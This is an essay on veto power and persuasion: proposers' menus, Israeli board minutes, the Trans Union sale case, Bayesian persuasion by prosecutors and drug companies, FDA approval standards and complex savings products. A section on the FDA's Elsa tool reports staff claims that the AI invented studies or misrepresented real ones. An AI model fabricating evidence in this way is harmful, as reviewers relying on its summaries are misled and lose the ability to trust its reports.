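The consultants couldn't predict which clients would refuse. This kind of uncertainty can help a veto holder a lot, as Kartik and colleagues show in a model where outcomes lie on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's favourite at 1. The proposer has no expertise that the veto holder lacks, but he doesn't know her favourite point. He can offer her a menu, from which she picks one option or none. Salespeople do this when they show a customer a few products. A bill that authorises spending up to a limit also offers a menu, because the executive can choose any amount within the limit.

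Suppose the proposer is offering every point from 0 to 1 and considers removing those between 0.3 and 0.5. A veto holder whose favourite is between 0.3 and 0.4 would then choose 0.3, which is worse for the proposer. One whose favourite is between 0.4 and 0.5 would choose 0.5, which is better for the proposer. If lower favourites are at least as common as higher ones, the proposer gains nothing on average, and if he dislikes risk he loses. The same is true of any other gap, so he offers the whole range, and a veto holder whose favourite is 0.4 gets 0.4.

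She would do worse if he could make only one offer. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) analyses a case in which her favourite outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from some point below 0 up to 1, and each side's loss is the squared distance of the outcome from its favourite. His best single offer is 2/3. She refuses it if her favourite is below 1/3, even when both would have preferred a smaller change to none.

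The proposer's best menu is sometimes narrower than the whole range. If higher favourites are more common and he cares only about the average outcome, he offers only 1. In many intermediate cases he offers everything above some minimum, which tends to rise when he thinks the veto holder's preferences are closer to his own. Managers usually give more freedom to subordinates who share their aims, but this proposer gives less, because he offers the veto holder a choice only for fear that she will refuse.

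### What she loses if he can predict her answer

The proposer can shorten the menu if he has even partial knowledge of the veto holder's preferences. If he knows that her favourite is at least 0.2, he can drop everything below 0.4, because she would accept 0.4 even if her favourite were exactly 0.2. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, he expects her favourite to be about 0.45, and the lowest option on the menu rises to 0.9 as his uncertainty shrinks to nothing.

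If he knows her favourite exactly and it is below 0.5, he goes back to the single offer that leaves her no better off than the status quo. If it is above 0.5, he offers 1, which she prefers to the status quo, but she can no longer choose anything in between. When her favourite is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, her average loss, measured as squared distance from her favourite, is zero with the full menu and 0.083 when he knows her favourite. Similarly, a seller who can tell from a customer's past purchases what she would accept has little reason to show her anything she would like better.

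The veto holder benefits from keeping her preferences private only if she knows them herself. In Kim and colleagues' model, neither side knows which policy would suit her, and the proposer decides what evidence to produce. He then does as well by making a single proposal as he could by letting her choose from any menu of proposals.

Suppose her favourite is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. By their method, his best plan is to arrange a test that shows only whether it is above −1/3. If it is, her favourite is 1/3 on average, and he proposes 2/3, which is as good for her as doing nothing. She accepts two times in three and on average gains nothing. If she had known her favourite and kept it to herself, he would have let her choose anything from 0 to 1, and she would have got her favourite whenever it was in that range.

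## Corporate boards and what a low refusal rate shows

Company boards can refuse much of what their managers propose, but they meet in private, so outsiders seldom learn how often they refuse. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses the full minutes of 402 board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies. The state owned nine of these outright and about half of each of the other two. The directors saw only one option 99% of the time and disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. Yet in 63% of the meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative or didn't vote with the chief executive at least once.

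In the 2011 version of their paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach put the rate of disagreement at 3.3%, but their tables show that this is the share of votes that weren't unanimous.

The minutes cover 1,422 decisions. About a quarter were formalities, such as approving the minutes of the last meeting, and excluding them raises the rate of disagreement only to about 3%. The rate was 4.5% on financial and staffing matters. On business matters, the boards departed from the chief executive's proposal in 2 of 192 decisions. The boards took initiatives on about 8% of the issues they discussed, ranging from small changes to a lease to a new company car policy that one board worked out over two meetings.

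The sample covers only eleven companies in one small country, each for one year. Government ministers choose the directors, who earn $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment doesn't depend on the company's performance. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect that directors with more money at stake would be more active. The minutes also leave out anything the directors and the chief executive settled outside the meetings. But researchers who interviewed directors of large American companies found a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive, so the low refusal rate is probably not peculiar to Israel or to state ownership.

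### Powerless and powerful rubber stamps

Two of the Israeli companies wanted to offer early retirement to a large number of employees, at heavy cost. In one, a director asked about the costs, the chief executive gave a total without breaking it down, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. In the other, the chief executive gave detailed figures, but the directors still wanted to know which employees would qualify and what kind of people would replace them. They got the answers at the next meeting, discussed them, and approved the plan, so the two boards look the same in a count of votes.

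A veto holder who approves everything may have no power because she can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, or she may have power because the proposer expects her to refuse bad proposals and so doesn't make them. The owner in the roof example never refused a quote, but she had power because her veto kept the builder from offering some quotes. Judges who grant nearly every warrant application could be in either position.

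The approval rate can't distinguish between the two, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chief executive has 100 ideas in a year, 60 good ones that would benefit the shareholders and 40 bad ones that would benefit only him. The board approves every good idea it sees and catches each bad one with some fixed probability. He gains 1 from a bad idea that gets through and loses 3 in standing from one that the board refuses. He therefore expects to gain from proposing a bad idea only if the board's chance of catching it is below one in four.

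| Chance of catching a bad idea | Ideas proposed | Ideas refused | Bad ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 6.25% | 100 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 8 | 32 |
| 30% | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The mediocre board in the third row refuses the most proposals, yet it still lets 32 bad ideas through. A refusal rate of 2.5%, like that of the Israeli boards, could come from a board that misses 15 out of 16 bad proposals, or from a very good board whose chief executive occasionally misjudges what it will accept.

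The board in the last row would miss 70% of the bad ideas if it saw them, but it never sees them because the chief executive has so much to lose from a refusal. If he had nothing to lose, he would propose all 40, and the board would approve 28 of them. A veto holder's power therefore depends partly on what else she can do to the proposer. In the Israeli companies, four chief executives left or were on their way out during the years covered. At least two of them went because the board wanted them gone, although their departures may have looked voluntary from outside. A chief executive with a board like that has good reason to avoid a refusal.

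The veto holder doesn't always benefit when proposals are held back. A proposer who fears refusal may also withhold good ideas that are hard to defend, as the agents who pandered did.

### Tests that can separate them

The most direct test is to plant some proposals that the veto holder ought to refuse and count how many she catches. Researchers have done this with computer commands, and an auditor could do it with false invoices, but a fake merger would be hard to stage for a board. The planted proposals also have to be about as hard to spot as real bad ones, or the result will overstate her ability.

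A count of refusals understates directors' influence if managers withdraw or rewrite proposals when directors object before the vote. The Israeli minutes contain many objections that had disappeared by the time of the vote, but objections can disappear for other reasons. Two of the boards thought the annual budget needed large cuts. One sent the chief executive away to write a new budget. At the other, the chief executive told the directors that he regarded their intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved the budget unchanged. Those directors were able to judge the proposal, but they gave way to avoid a conflict with the chief executive.

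Some of the bargaining happens before the board meets. Each extra director at a meeting made disagreement with the chief executive about 20% more likely. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest this may be because a chief executive finds it harder to win over a larger board beforehand.

Another test is to see what changes when the veto holder becomes better informed. If she was powerless before, she should start refusing more proposals, and the proposals should eventually improve, whereas little should change if she was already powerful. In the Israeli data, boards asked more questions and disagreed more often when the directors present had more executive experience. Experience shouldn't have made this difference if chief executives were already withholding every proposal an experienced director would refuse. So less experienced directors probably approved some proposals that experienced ones would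 have refused. The evidence is thin because it rests on only about 35 refusals, and the companies differed in other ways that could explain the pattern.

Another test is to compare proposals that need a veto holder's approval with similar ones that don't. British rules once required shareholders to vote on any acquisition above a certain size relative to the buyer, and left smaller ones to the board. Becht, Polo and Rossi (2015), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, studied such deals from 1992 to 2010. When companies announced deals that needed a vote, their shareholders gained 8 cents per dollar, or $13.6 billion in total. When the deals didn't need a vote, shareholders lost $3 billion. In the United States, where companies could choose whether to hold a vote, shareholders lost $214 billion on comparable deals.

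The size rule made it possible to compare deals just above the line with deals just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. Rossi and Polo (2017), in the published version, report that this comparison also points to the vote as the cause, rather than to large acquisitions being better than small ones.

The shareholders didn't block any of these deals. Polo, Becht and Rossi (2019), in a later article under the same title, explain that managers and their bankers had a good idea well in advance of how a vote would go, and that managers would have seen defeat as a strong vote of no confidence. These are the conditions in the last row of the table, and the British shareholders look like a powerful rubber stamp. Unlike many veto holders, they could also see what other investors thought of a deal before they voted, because the buyer's share price moved as soon as it announced the deal, and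 many could consult professional advisers.

### What management lets directors know

A board can't catch a bad idea it never hears about. One of the Israeli companies lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. The chief executive kept the directors informed about his negotiations, but he chose the new partner himself and announced the choice as an update. Two meetings later the directors approved the legal papers, their only vote on the matter. Strategy took up only 1% of the issues that the eleven boards discussed.

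At another company, the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors eventually agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job and told him so, and he found a post elsewhere. But this took many months, during which they voted on his proposals without the figures.

Directors don't always want more choice, either. Some asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say clearly which one it preferred. One board was asked to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions that would dramatically change the company's results. It refused, and told the parties to agree on one set and bring it back for approval. The dispute went on for several months before the directors chose.

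*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive's decision about how much to tell his board. The board advises and monitors him, and if its monitoring succeeds, it can impose the project it prefers. Telling the directors more improves their advice, but it also gives them more to gain from overruling him, so they monitor him more closely. A more independent board also monitors him more closely, which gives him more reason to withhold information.

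Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive gains 10 from good advice and loses 40 when the board overrules him. A friendly board would overrule him 10% of the time if he told it nothing and 30% of the time if he told it everything. Telling it everything adds 0.2 × 40 = 8 to his expected loss, which is less than the advice is worth, so he tells it everything. With a stricter board, full disclosure would raise the chance of being overruled from 10% to 50%. That would add 16 to his expected loss, so he tells it nothing.

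If the advice is also worth 10 to the shareholders and each overruling is worth 20, the friendly board brings them 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16 and the strict board brings them 0.1 × 20 = 2. The strict board would have brought them 20 if it had known as much as the friendly one, but it knows less because it is strict. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

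There is a hint of this in the Israeli data, where boards asked for less information and disagreed less when outside directors made up a larger share of those present. Perhaps chief executives told outside directors less, or perhaps those directors knew too little about the business to know what to ask, but it isn't possible to tell which from the minutes.

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive shares information with the board because he wants its advice. A pure veto holder gives no advice, so a proposer has no such reason to inform her and need only tell her enough to get her approval. She can push him to tell her more by refusing any proposal he hasn't explained, if she is willing to lose some good ones.

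### The sale of Trans Union

The directors in the Delaware Supreme Court case *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) didn't challenge their chief executive's proposal at all. Their company, Trans Union, was a large American business that leased railway cars. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was approaching retirement and had decided to look for a buyer, partly because the company couldn't use all its tax credits.

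The finance chief, Donald Romans, had made rough calculations for a leveraged buy-out, in which a buyer borrows most of the price and repays it from the company's earnings. They suggested that a buyer could easily finance $50 a share but would find $60 very difficult. Van Gorkom settled on $55. He had the company's controller test whether a buyer could repay most of the loan within five years, and told him to keep the work from other staff. On 13 September 1980 he took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to the price and demanded an answer from the board by the evening of Sunday 21 September.

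Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on the Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was for. An hour before the meeting, he told the senior managers about the deal, and nearly all of them opposed it. Romans thought the price was too low. Van Gorkom then spoke to the board for 20 minutes. The directors had no documents to study, and he didn't tell them that he had proposed the $55 himself or how he had arrived at it. Romans told them that $55 was in the fair range, but at the low end. After about two hours they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

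The seemingly generous premium of $17 over the trading price of about $38 was poor evidence that $55 a share was enough, because the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued the company. Van Gorkom's figure was an estimate of what a buyer could borrow and repay, and nobody had worked out what the whole company was worth.

There was also no emergency, and the only deadline was the one set by the buyer. In July, management had forecast that income would grow by about 20% a year and had told the board that there was plenty of time to decide what to do with the spare cash.

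The court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. It didn't require them to hire an outside valuer, and it accepted that directors may rely in good faith on what their officers tell them. But no director had asked Romans, who was in the room, why $55 was at the bottom of his range, or asked to see his study. If they had, he would presumably have told them that the study wasn't a valuation and that senior management thought the offer inadequate, which could have changed their estimate a good deal.

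The directors argued that the market tested the price afterward, because other bidders had months to make a better offer. But the original agreement barred the company from seeking other offers. In October the directors approved amendments that were supposed to lift this ban, again without seeing the text, and the written version made it harder to accept a rival bid. General Electric's credit arm was interested but wouldn't bid unless Trans Union first cancelled its agreement with Pritzker, which Trans Union's chief executive refused to do.

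The shareholders also had a veto. In February 1981, holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the sale and 7.25% voted against. The court gave the vote no weight because the board had misinformed the shareholders, who relied on the same unexamined number as the board. The papers they received presented Romans's $55 to $65 as a range for the value of the company and left out that the board had never valued it.

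Justice McNeilly, dissenting, thought it absurd to suppose that anyone had fooled these directors with a "fast shuffle". The five insiders had worked for the company for 116 years between them. Four of the five outsiders were chief executives, one of whom had been involved in more than 30 takeovers. McNeilly thought the directors knew the company well enough to decide on the spot. This is a serious argument about their knowledge of Trans Union's business, and two hours may be enough for someone who has followed a company for years. But they couldn't have known from experience where the $55 had come from, and Van Gorkom hadn't told them.

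### What the ruling changed

The Delaware Supreme Court sent the case back for a hearing on what the shares had been worth, with damages to follow if they had been worth more than $55. It never found that $55 was too low. Critics could therefore say that the court was punishing directors for a sale at a large premium. Daniel Fischel, a law professor at Chicago, called the ruling one of the worst in the history of corporate law, as William Carney recalled in Carney, Jacobs and colleagues' *Roundtable Discussion* (2001).

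*Smith v. Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware courts have made directors with no personal interest in a deal pay for a lack of care, according to an online law casebook's introduction to the case. The price of directors' liability insurance then rose sharply, and Delaware's legislature allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for such failures in their charters. Most companies now do so. The casebook's editors doubt that a Delaware court would hold directors liable on the same facts today, even without that protection.

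For a short time after the ruling, directors risked paying damages if they approved what they hadn't examined, but the legislature soon let companies remove most of that risk. Courts can still examine how a board reached its decision, and some legal scholars complain that Delaware law has come to focus too much on procedure and too little on directors' judgement. They are partly right, because a board can hold a longer meeting and commission a valuation without understanding the proposal any better. The Trans Union directors had done neither. In 2022 Delaware allowed companies to extend the protection from damages to their officers, who prepare many of the proposals that boards approve.

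## Evidence designed to win approval

The Trans Union directors approved a sale on almost no evidence. Most proposers bring more evidence than Van Gorkom did, but they usually decide what evidence to gather. A drug company, for example, designs the trials of its own drug. Choosing the test can greatly help a proposer win approval, even if he reports every result truthfully and the veto holder knows exactly how he chose it.

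Bayesian persuasion means choosing in advance which evidence to produce so that a rational receiver does what the sender wants as often as possible. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) uses an example about a prosecutor and a judge to show how much the sender can gain this way.

### The prosecutor's investigation

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He doesn't know who is guilty, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report everything he finds.

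If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everybody and is right 70 times. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants and is always right.

The prosecutor does best with an investigation designed to incriminate some innocent defendants as well as the guilty ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows these rates, so when she sees an incriminating result, she puts the probability of guilt at 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She acquits the other 40 defendants, who are all innocent.

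She therefore convicts 60 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She is right about those 30 and the 40 she acquits, so 70 of her verdicts are correct, the same number as if she had seen no evidence.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, and only 30 are. To reach 60, he needs all 30 convicted, since each one allows him to get an innocent person convicted too. The judge is therefore certain that anyone she acquits is innocent, but she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting the rest, because if she clearly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could loosen the investigation a bit more. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features are general.

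The same reasoning gives a formula for any decision to accept or refuse. Let *p* be the prior probability that a proposal is good and *t* the veto holder's approval threshold. If *p* is below *t*, a share *t* of the proposals she approves must be good, and the good ones make up only *p* of the total. The proposer can therefore get at most

*p*/*t*

of his proposals approved, which for the prosecutor is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If *p* is already at or above *t*, she approves everything without evidence, and he has no reason to show her any.

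Kamenica and Gentzkow derive the formula from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. The graph is a step, at 0 below *t* and at 1 from *t* upwards. Her posteriors must average to the prior, *p*, so the sender does best by splitting them between 0 and *t*. His payoff then lies on the straight line from the origin to the top of the step, and the height of that line at *p* is *p*/*t*. With more than two possible decisions the graph has more steps, but the method is the same.

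The patient with the bad knee had a prior of 60% and a threshold of 75%. Her scan led to an operation in 55 cases out of 100 and was worth 1.5 to her on average. A surgeon who could design the scan and wanted to operate as often as possible would choose one that cleared all 60 patients who would gain and 20 of the 40 who would be worse off. She would then accept in 80 cases. The 60 good results, worth 10 each, would cancel the 20 bad ones at −30 each, so the scan would be worth nothing to her.

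Outsiders would have trouble detecting this from the verdicts. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, asks what a newcomer could infer about a court that convicts 40% of defendants. If prosecutors designed every investigation to get as many convictions as possible, half of those convicted and none of those acquitted are guilty, or 20% of all defendants. If prosecutors wanted as many acquittals as possible, all of those convicted and half of those acquitted are guilty, or 70% of all defendants. An approval rate is as ambiguous here as it was for company boards.

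### What a stricter standard buys

If the judge could commit to convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor would have to make the investigation strict enough to incriminate only three or four innocent people out of every 100 defendants. The table shows the results under different standards.

| She convicts at | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Right verdicts |
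|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 70% | 43 | 13 | 87 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Her stricter standard frees no guilty people, because the prosecutor responds by producing better evidence. This holds only if better evidence exists and costs him nothing, and in drug trials it is expensive.

Keeping to the standard is also hard. Suppose she announces a 90% standard, but the prosecutor's investigation incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones. Each of these 50 people is 60% likely to be guilty. She makes 30 mistakes if she acquits them all, as she announced, but only 20 if she convicts them all. It is too late to get the better investigation, so she will want to convict. If the prosecutor expects this, he will ignore her announcement, and she will be back at 70 right verdicts. She needs something that stops her from giving in, such as a higher court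 that would overturn the conviction, or a long series of cases in which giving in once would mean losing the better evidence in all the later ones.

### A judge who can investigate

The judge doesn't need to promise anything if she can investigate for herself with moderate effort. Suppose she can find out for certain whether a defendant is guilty, and the effort is a tenth as bad for her as a wrong verdict. If guilt is 50% likely, she gains a lot by checking. If it is 95% likely, checking would prevent a mistake only one time in 20, so she convicts without it. She checks whenever the probability of guilt is between 10% and 90%.

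The loose investigation no longer works for the prosecutor, because the judge would check all 60 of the people it incriminates and convict only 30. He gets more convictions with evidence that makes guilt 90% likely, since she then convicts 33 people without checking. Her verdicts are right 97% of the time, the same as if she had committed to the 90% standard. If she would give up three-tenths of a right verdict to avoid a check, the 70% row of the table applies. If she would give up more than half, she never checks, and the prosecutor can ignore the possibility.

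Like the roof owner's veto, the judge's power to check can work without being used, but only if the prosecutor believes she would use it. A judge with 1,000 cases waiting may not have time for even a quick check.

### Proposers who pick their results

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model has to report whatever he finds. This requirement helps him, because if he could say anything he liked, the judge would ignore his report and acquit every defendant.

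The prosecutor can win just as many convictions even if he is occasionally able to falsify results. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) describes earlier work by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin in which the sender can sometimes change the result before the receiver sees it. Suppose the prosecutor can do this in one case out of five, and the judge can't tell which. He falsely incriminates 14 of the 70 innocent defendants, but he can keep the total number of innocent people incriminated at 30 by running a stricter investigation in the other cases. The judge still convicts 60 people. But if he can tamper with half of the results, he incriminates at least 35 innocent people along with the 30 guilty. An incriminating result then means that guilt is at most 46% likely, so she never convicts.

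Selecting among true results is harder to rule out than forgery. If the judge knows that the prosecutor has the full facts and could prove them, she can take his silence as a sign of innocence, because he would have spoken up if he could prove guilt. She then always reaches the right verdict. The inference is weaker when she doesn't know how much he has investigated. A company might show a regulator one favourable study because it ran only one, or because it ran five and the other four went badly.

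Arieli and Stewart model this second situation. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer adopts it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. By the formula, a seller who had to publish everything could sell in 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, of cases. Their seller instead runs studies in private and chooses which results to show. Suppose half of all sellers can run one study, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on, and the buyer can't tell how many a particular seller ran.

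In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, he repeats one study as often as he can and shows a favourable result if he gets one. A good product always passes this study and a bad one passes 20% of the time, so a favourable result, taken alone, would make the product 83% likely to be good. The buyer allows for results he may have hidden and lowers this to 75%, which is still high enough for her to adopt. Because the seller can repeat the study, bad products are adopted a third of the time. He sells in two-thirds of cases, the same share as if he had been forced to publish his results.

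A buyer who takes results at face value does much worse. She would accept a looser study that a bad product passes a third of the time. If sellers can repeat the study, half of the bad products would get through, and only two-thirds of the products she adopted would be good, which is below her threshold. Selective reporting therefore harms buyers unless they allow for it and insist on stronger results. Arieli and Stewart's conclusion requires that every seller can run at least one study and that the buyer has a response the seller likes no better than the ones he would get with commitment. The second condition always holds for a seller who always wants the sale.

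### Persuasion in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how much it matters that the sender is bound by his announced plan. The sender announced how he would report the colour of a ball, and wanted the receiver to guess red although only one ball in three was red. After seeing the ball he could revise his plan, but with some probability the original plan took effect anyway. He could send any message in some sessions, but had to tell the truth or stay silent in others.

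The theory predicts that binding the sender to his plan makes the receiver better informed if the sender can lie, and less well informed if he can't. Unless he is bound, a sender who can lie will always say "red", so his messages carry no information. A sender who can't lie and isn't bound will always reveal a red ball, so silence means blue. If he is bound, he does better to keep quiet about all the red balls and half of the blue ones, so that silence becomes a reason to guess red.

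Participants moved in the predicted direction under both rules. But some senders paid too little attention to whether their plans would bind them, and revealed too much when they had to be truthful and too little when they could lie. Receivers therefore learned more under the truthful rule than the theory predicts. This is encouraging for a veto holder who can demand verifiable evidence, although a drug company has more practice at designing evidence than the participants did.

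### Drug approval in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a company's drug but doesn't develop drugs itself. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, trace how its power grew. A 1906 law only punished companies for adulterating or mislabelling medicines. In 1938, after a drug containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, amendments in 1962 let the FDA set standards for the research itself. Henry and Ottaviani treat the modern agency as committing to a standard before the research starts.

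Before a trial, a company normally writes down how many patients it will enrol, which outcome will decide success and how it will analyse the results. It can ask the FDA to agree to the design in advance, and the agency can then back out only for a serious scientific reason that emerges later. These commitments make it harder for the company to search its data for a favourable comparison and for the FDA to change its standard afterwards. Companies also submit data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can run their own analyses and find errors or convenient omissions that a summary would have hidden.

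These rules nearly force the company to make the full and honest report that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume. The company still has considerable choice in designing the test, including which patients to study and what to compare the drug with.

Without such rules, passing the usual statistical test means much less than it seems to. A useless drug passes a test at the 5% level 5% of the time. A company that ran five independent trials of a useless drug and submitted the best one would pass about 23% of the time. *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* estimates that, to allow for researchers who repeat or adjust their tests until something works, a two-sided test at 5% should require an effect 2.57 standard errors from zero, roughly the usual threshold for a 1% test, instead of 1.96.

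### Who bothers to run a trial

A drug that passes a 5% test also isn't necessarily 95% likely to work, because that likelihood depends on which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose 30 of every 100 drugs tested are effective, and an effective drug passes 80% of the time while a useless one passes 5% of the time. Then 24 effective drugs and 3.5 useless ones pass, so an approved drug is 87% likely to work. If only five in 100 are effective, four effective drugs and nearly five useless ones pass, and the figure falls to 46%, even though the test is just as strict.

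The bar itself affects that choice. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) makes the point that a lower standard of evidence gives companies a reason to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derives a simple rule for keeping hopeless drugs out. Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless, a trial costs *c*, and approval is worth *b*. If a useless drug passes with probability α, the company expects to gain α*b* − *c* from the trial. It stays away if

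α < *c*/*b*.

The significance level needed to deter companies from testing drugs they know are useless depends on the cost of the trial and the value of approval. If a trial costs $30 million and approval is worth $200 million, any level below 15% is enough. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the ratio of cost to value at about 15% for an average late-stage trial. The usual 5% is therefore stricter than deterrence alone requires, and it keeps some effective drugs that narrowly fail from reaching patients. But if approval were worth $1 billion, the limit would be 3%, and a company could test a drug it knew to be useless at the 5% level and expect to make $20 million.

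Tetenov's argument helps explain why regulators favour the status quo so heavily. If the regulator only wanted to choose the better treatment on the trial evidence, she would approve any drug that did even slightly better than the existing one. By one standard criterion, a 5% significance test is justified only if she minds harm from a bad drug about 102 times as much as the loss of an equally good one. The test makes more sense if people would submit an almost unlimited number of bad ideas given the chance. She can't easily find out whether they would, because she never sees the proposals that her standard has deterred.

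### When the company might give up

In Tetenov's model, the company mostly knows how good its product is. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company and the regulator start out equally uncertain, and the company pays for research as it goes and can stop at any time. Henry and Ottaviani reach the opposite conclusion from Tetenov about how strict the regulator should be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug is 30% likely to work and approval is worth $100 million to the company. The regulator is willing to approve at 50%. Evidence that could raise her estimate to 75% costs the company $30 million on average, and evidence that could raise it to 90% costs $40 million. By the formula, the company would succeed 40% of the time at the lower standard, for an expected profit of $10 million, and a third of the time at the higher one, for an expected loss of about $7 million.

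If the regulator has promised to approve at 75%, the company goes ahead. If she hasn't, she may well ask for more evidence once the company reaches 75%, because she values the extra information and doesn't pay for it. A company that expects this won't start, and patients lose the chance to get the drug. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator who can commit therefore chooses a more lenient standard than one who decides as she goes along, and both she and the company are better off. Henry and Ottaviani also mention work by McClellan, who found that a regulator with more freedom in designing her rule should start with a high standard and lower it if early results are disappointing, to keep the company from giving up.

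The judge wants to commit to being strict because the prosecutor's evidence is free, so he would always supply more of it. Henry and Ottaviani's regulator wants to commit to being lenient, but if research costs nothing and nobody minds waiting, she too commits to a standard that gets her the whole truth.

They even argue that when research is expensive enough, society does better if the company only has to satisfy a regulator who can't ask for more evidence. This conclusion counts the company's profits as well as patients' health, so a regulator who cares only about patients has no reason to accept it. If she is also responsible for the cost of trials, she may want a stricter standard to discourage companies from testing unpromising drugs. How much companies know before their last trial also matters, because a lenient standard encourages companies with bad drugs as well as those with uncertain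 ones.

The company's choice of trial can reveal some of what it knows. In Jiang's *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024), a company with favourable early evidence runs a more demanding trial than it otherwise would, to distinguish itself from companies with weaker drugs. The regulator then learns more than if the company had known nothing. This happens when good news isn't much more expensive to produce than bad news. Jiang thinks drug trials fit this condition, because a company has to pay for other treatment when its drug fails a patient. When good news is much more expensive, companies may all choose the same trial, and the regulator can learn less.

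### AI in the FDA's reviews

The FDA's ability to check matters for the same reason as the judge's, and the agency has tried to make checking faster with AI. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a tool based on a large language model that helps staff read, write and summarise. The FDA was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols, and the tool could also summarise reports of side effects. In December, when more than 70% of staff were using Elsa, the FDA added optional AI agents for multi-step tasks, including parts of pre-market reviews and the validation of reviews. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*, the agency said the agents would not make regulatory decisions.

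In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0. It also merged more than 40 sources of applications and other data into one platform and began connecting that platform to Elsa, so that staff would no longer have to upload each document themselves. The agency says its experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output.

Soon after the FDA launched Elsa, its generative AI tool, three employees told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." These complaints concern the first version, and the FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, as Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*. But Athni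 warns that with all the data in one place, a single mistake in retrieving or summarising it could spread through a whole review, and that reviewers who seldom read the original evidence may lose the skill to notice such mistakes.

In the judge example, a reliable tool that cut the effort of a check from 0.3 to 0.15 of the value of a right verdict would raise the judge's share of right verdicts from 87% to about 95%, because prosecutors would have to bring better evidence. She would save less effort if she also had to check the tool. The FDA's announcements give the share of staff who use Elsa but no error rates, so they don't show whether it has made reviewers harder to persuade with weak evidence.

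The agency is also short of people to do the verifying. It lost about 3,500 employees in April 2025, before rehiring some of them, and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. The commissioner and the AI chief who introduced Elsa have both left, though the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

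## Proposals made hard to understand

A proposer can disclose every relevant fact and still leave the veto holder unable to judge, because the proposer also decides how hard the facts are to follow. In 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole offered savers a product called Jayanne 4. It credited them with 5% a year for three years. In each of the next five years it credited another 5% only if the worst of four share indices stood no lower than at the start. After eight years savers got their money back plus the larger of two amounts, the total of these credits or the average growth of the indices, which was measured every six months and capped at 100%.

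*Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) describes an investment product that took in more than €2 billion from savers and returned 1.8% a year. Its return formula was stated in full, but to compare the product with a deposit account, a saver had to estimate how often the worst-performing of four indices would be below its starting level.

### Choosing how hard a proposal is to read

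In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (2023), Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco model a proposer who privately chooses whether his proposal is good or bad and whether to make it simpler or more complex. The veto holder reads it and accepts or refuses. She wants only good proposals, while the proposer earns something from any proposal she accepts and more from a bad one. Complexity is the chance that she mistakes a good proposal for a bad one or the reverse, and at 50% she learns nothing from reading it.

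The veto holder can see how complex a proposal is but not why. A tax law, for example, may be hard to read because somebody padded it or because the subject is difficult.

If designers could make a product perfectly clear, those with good products would do so. The veto holder would then infer that any unclear product was bad, and nobody would make bad ones. Problems arise when she sometimes misreads even a clear product.

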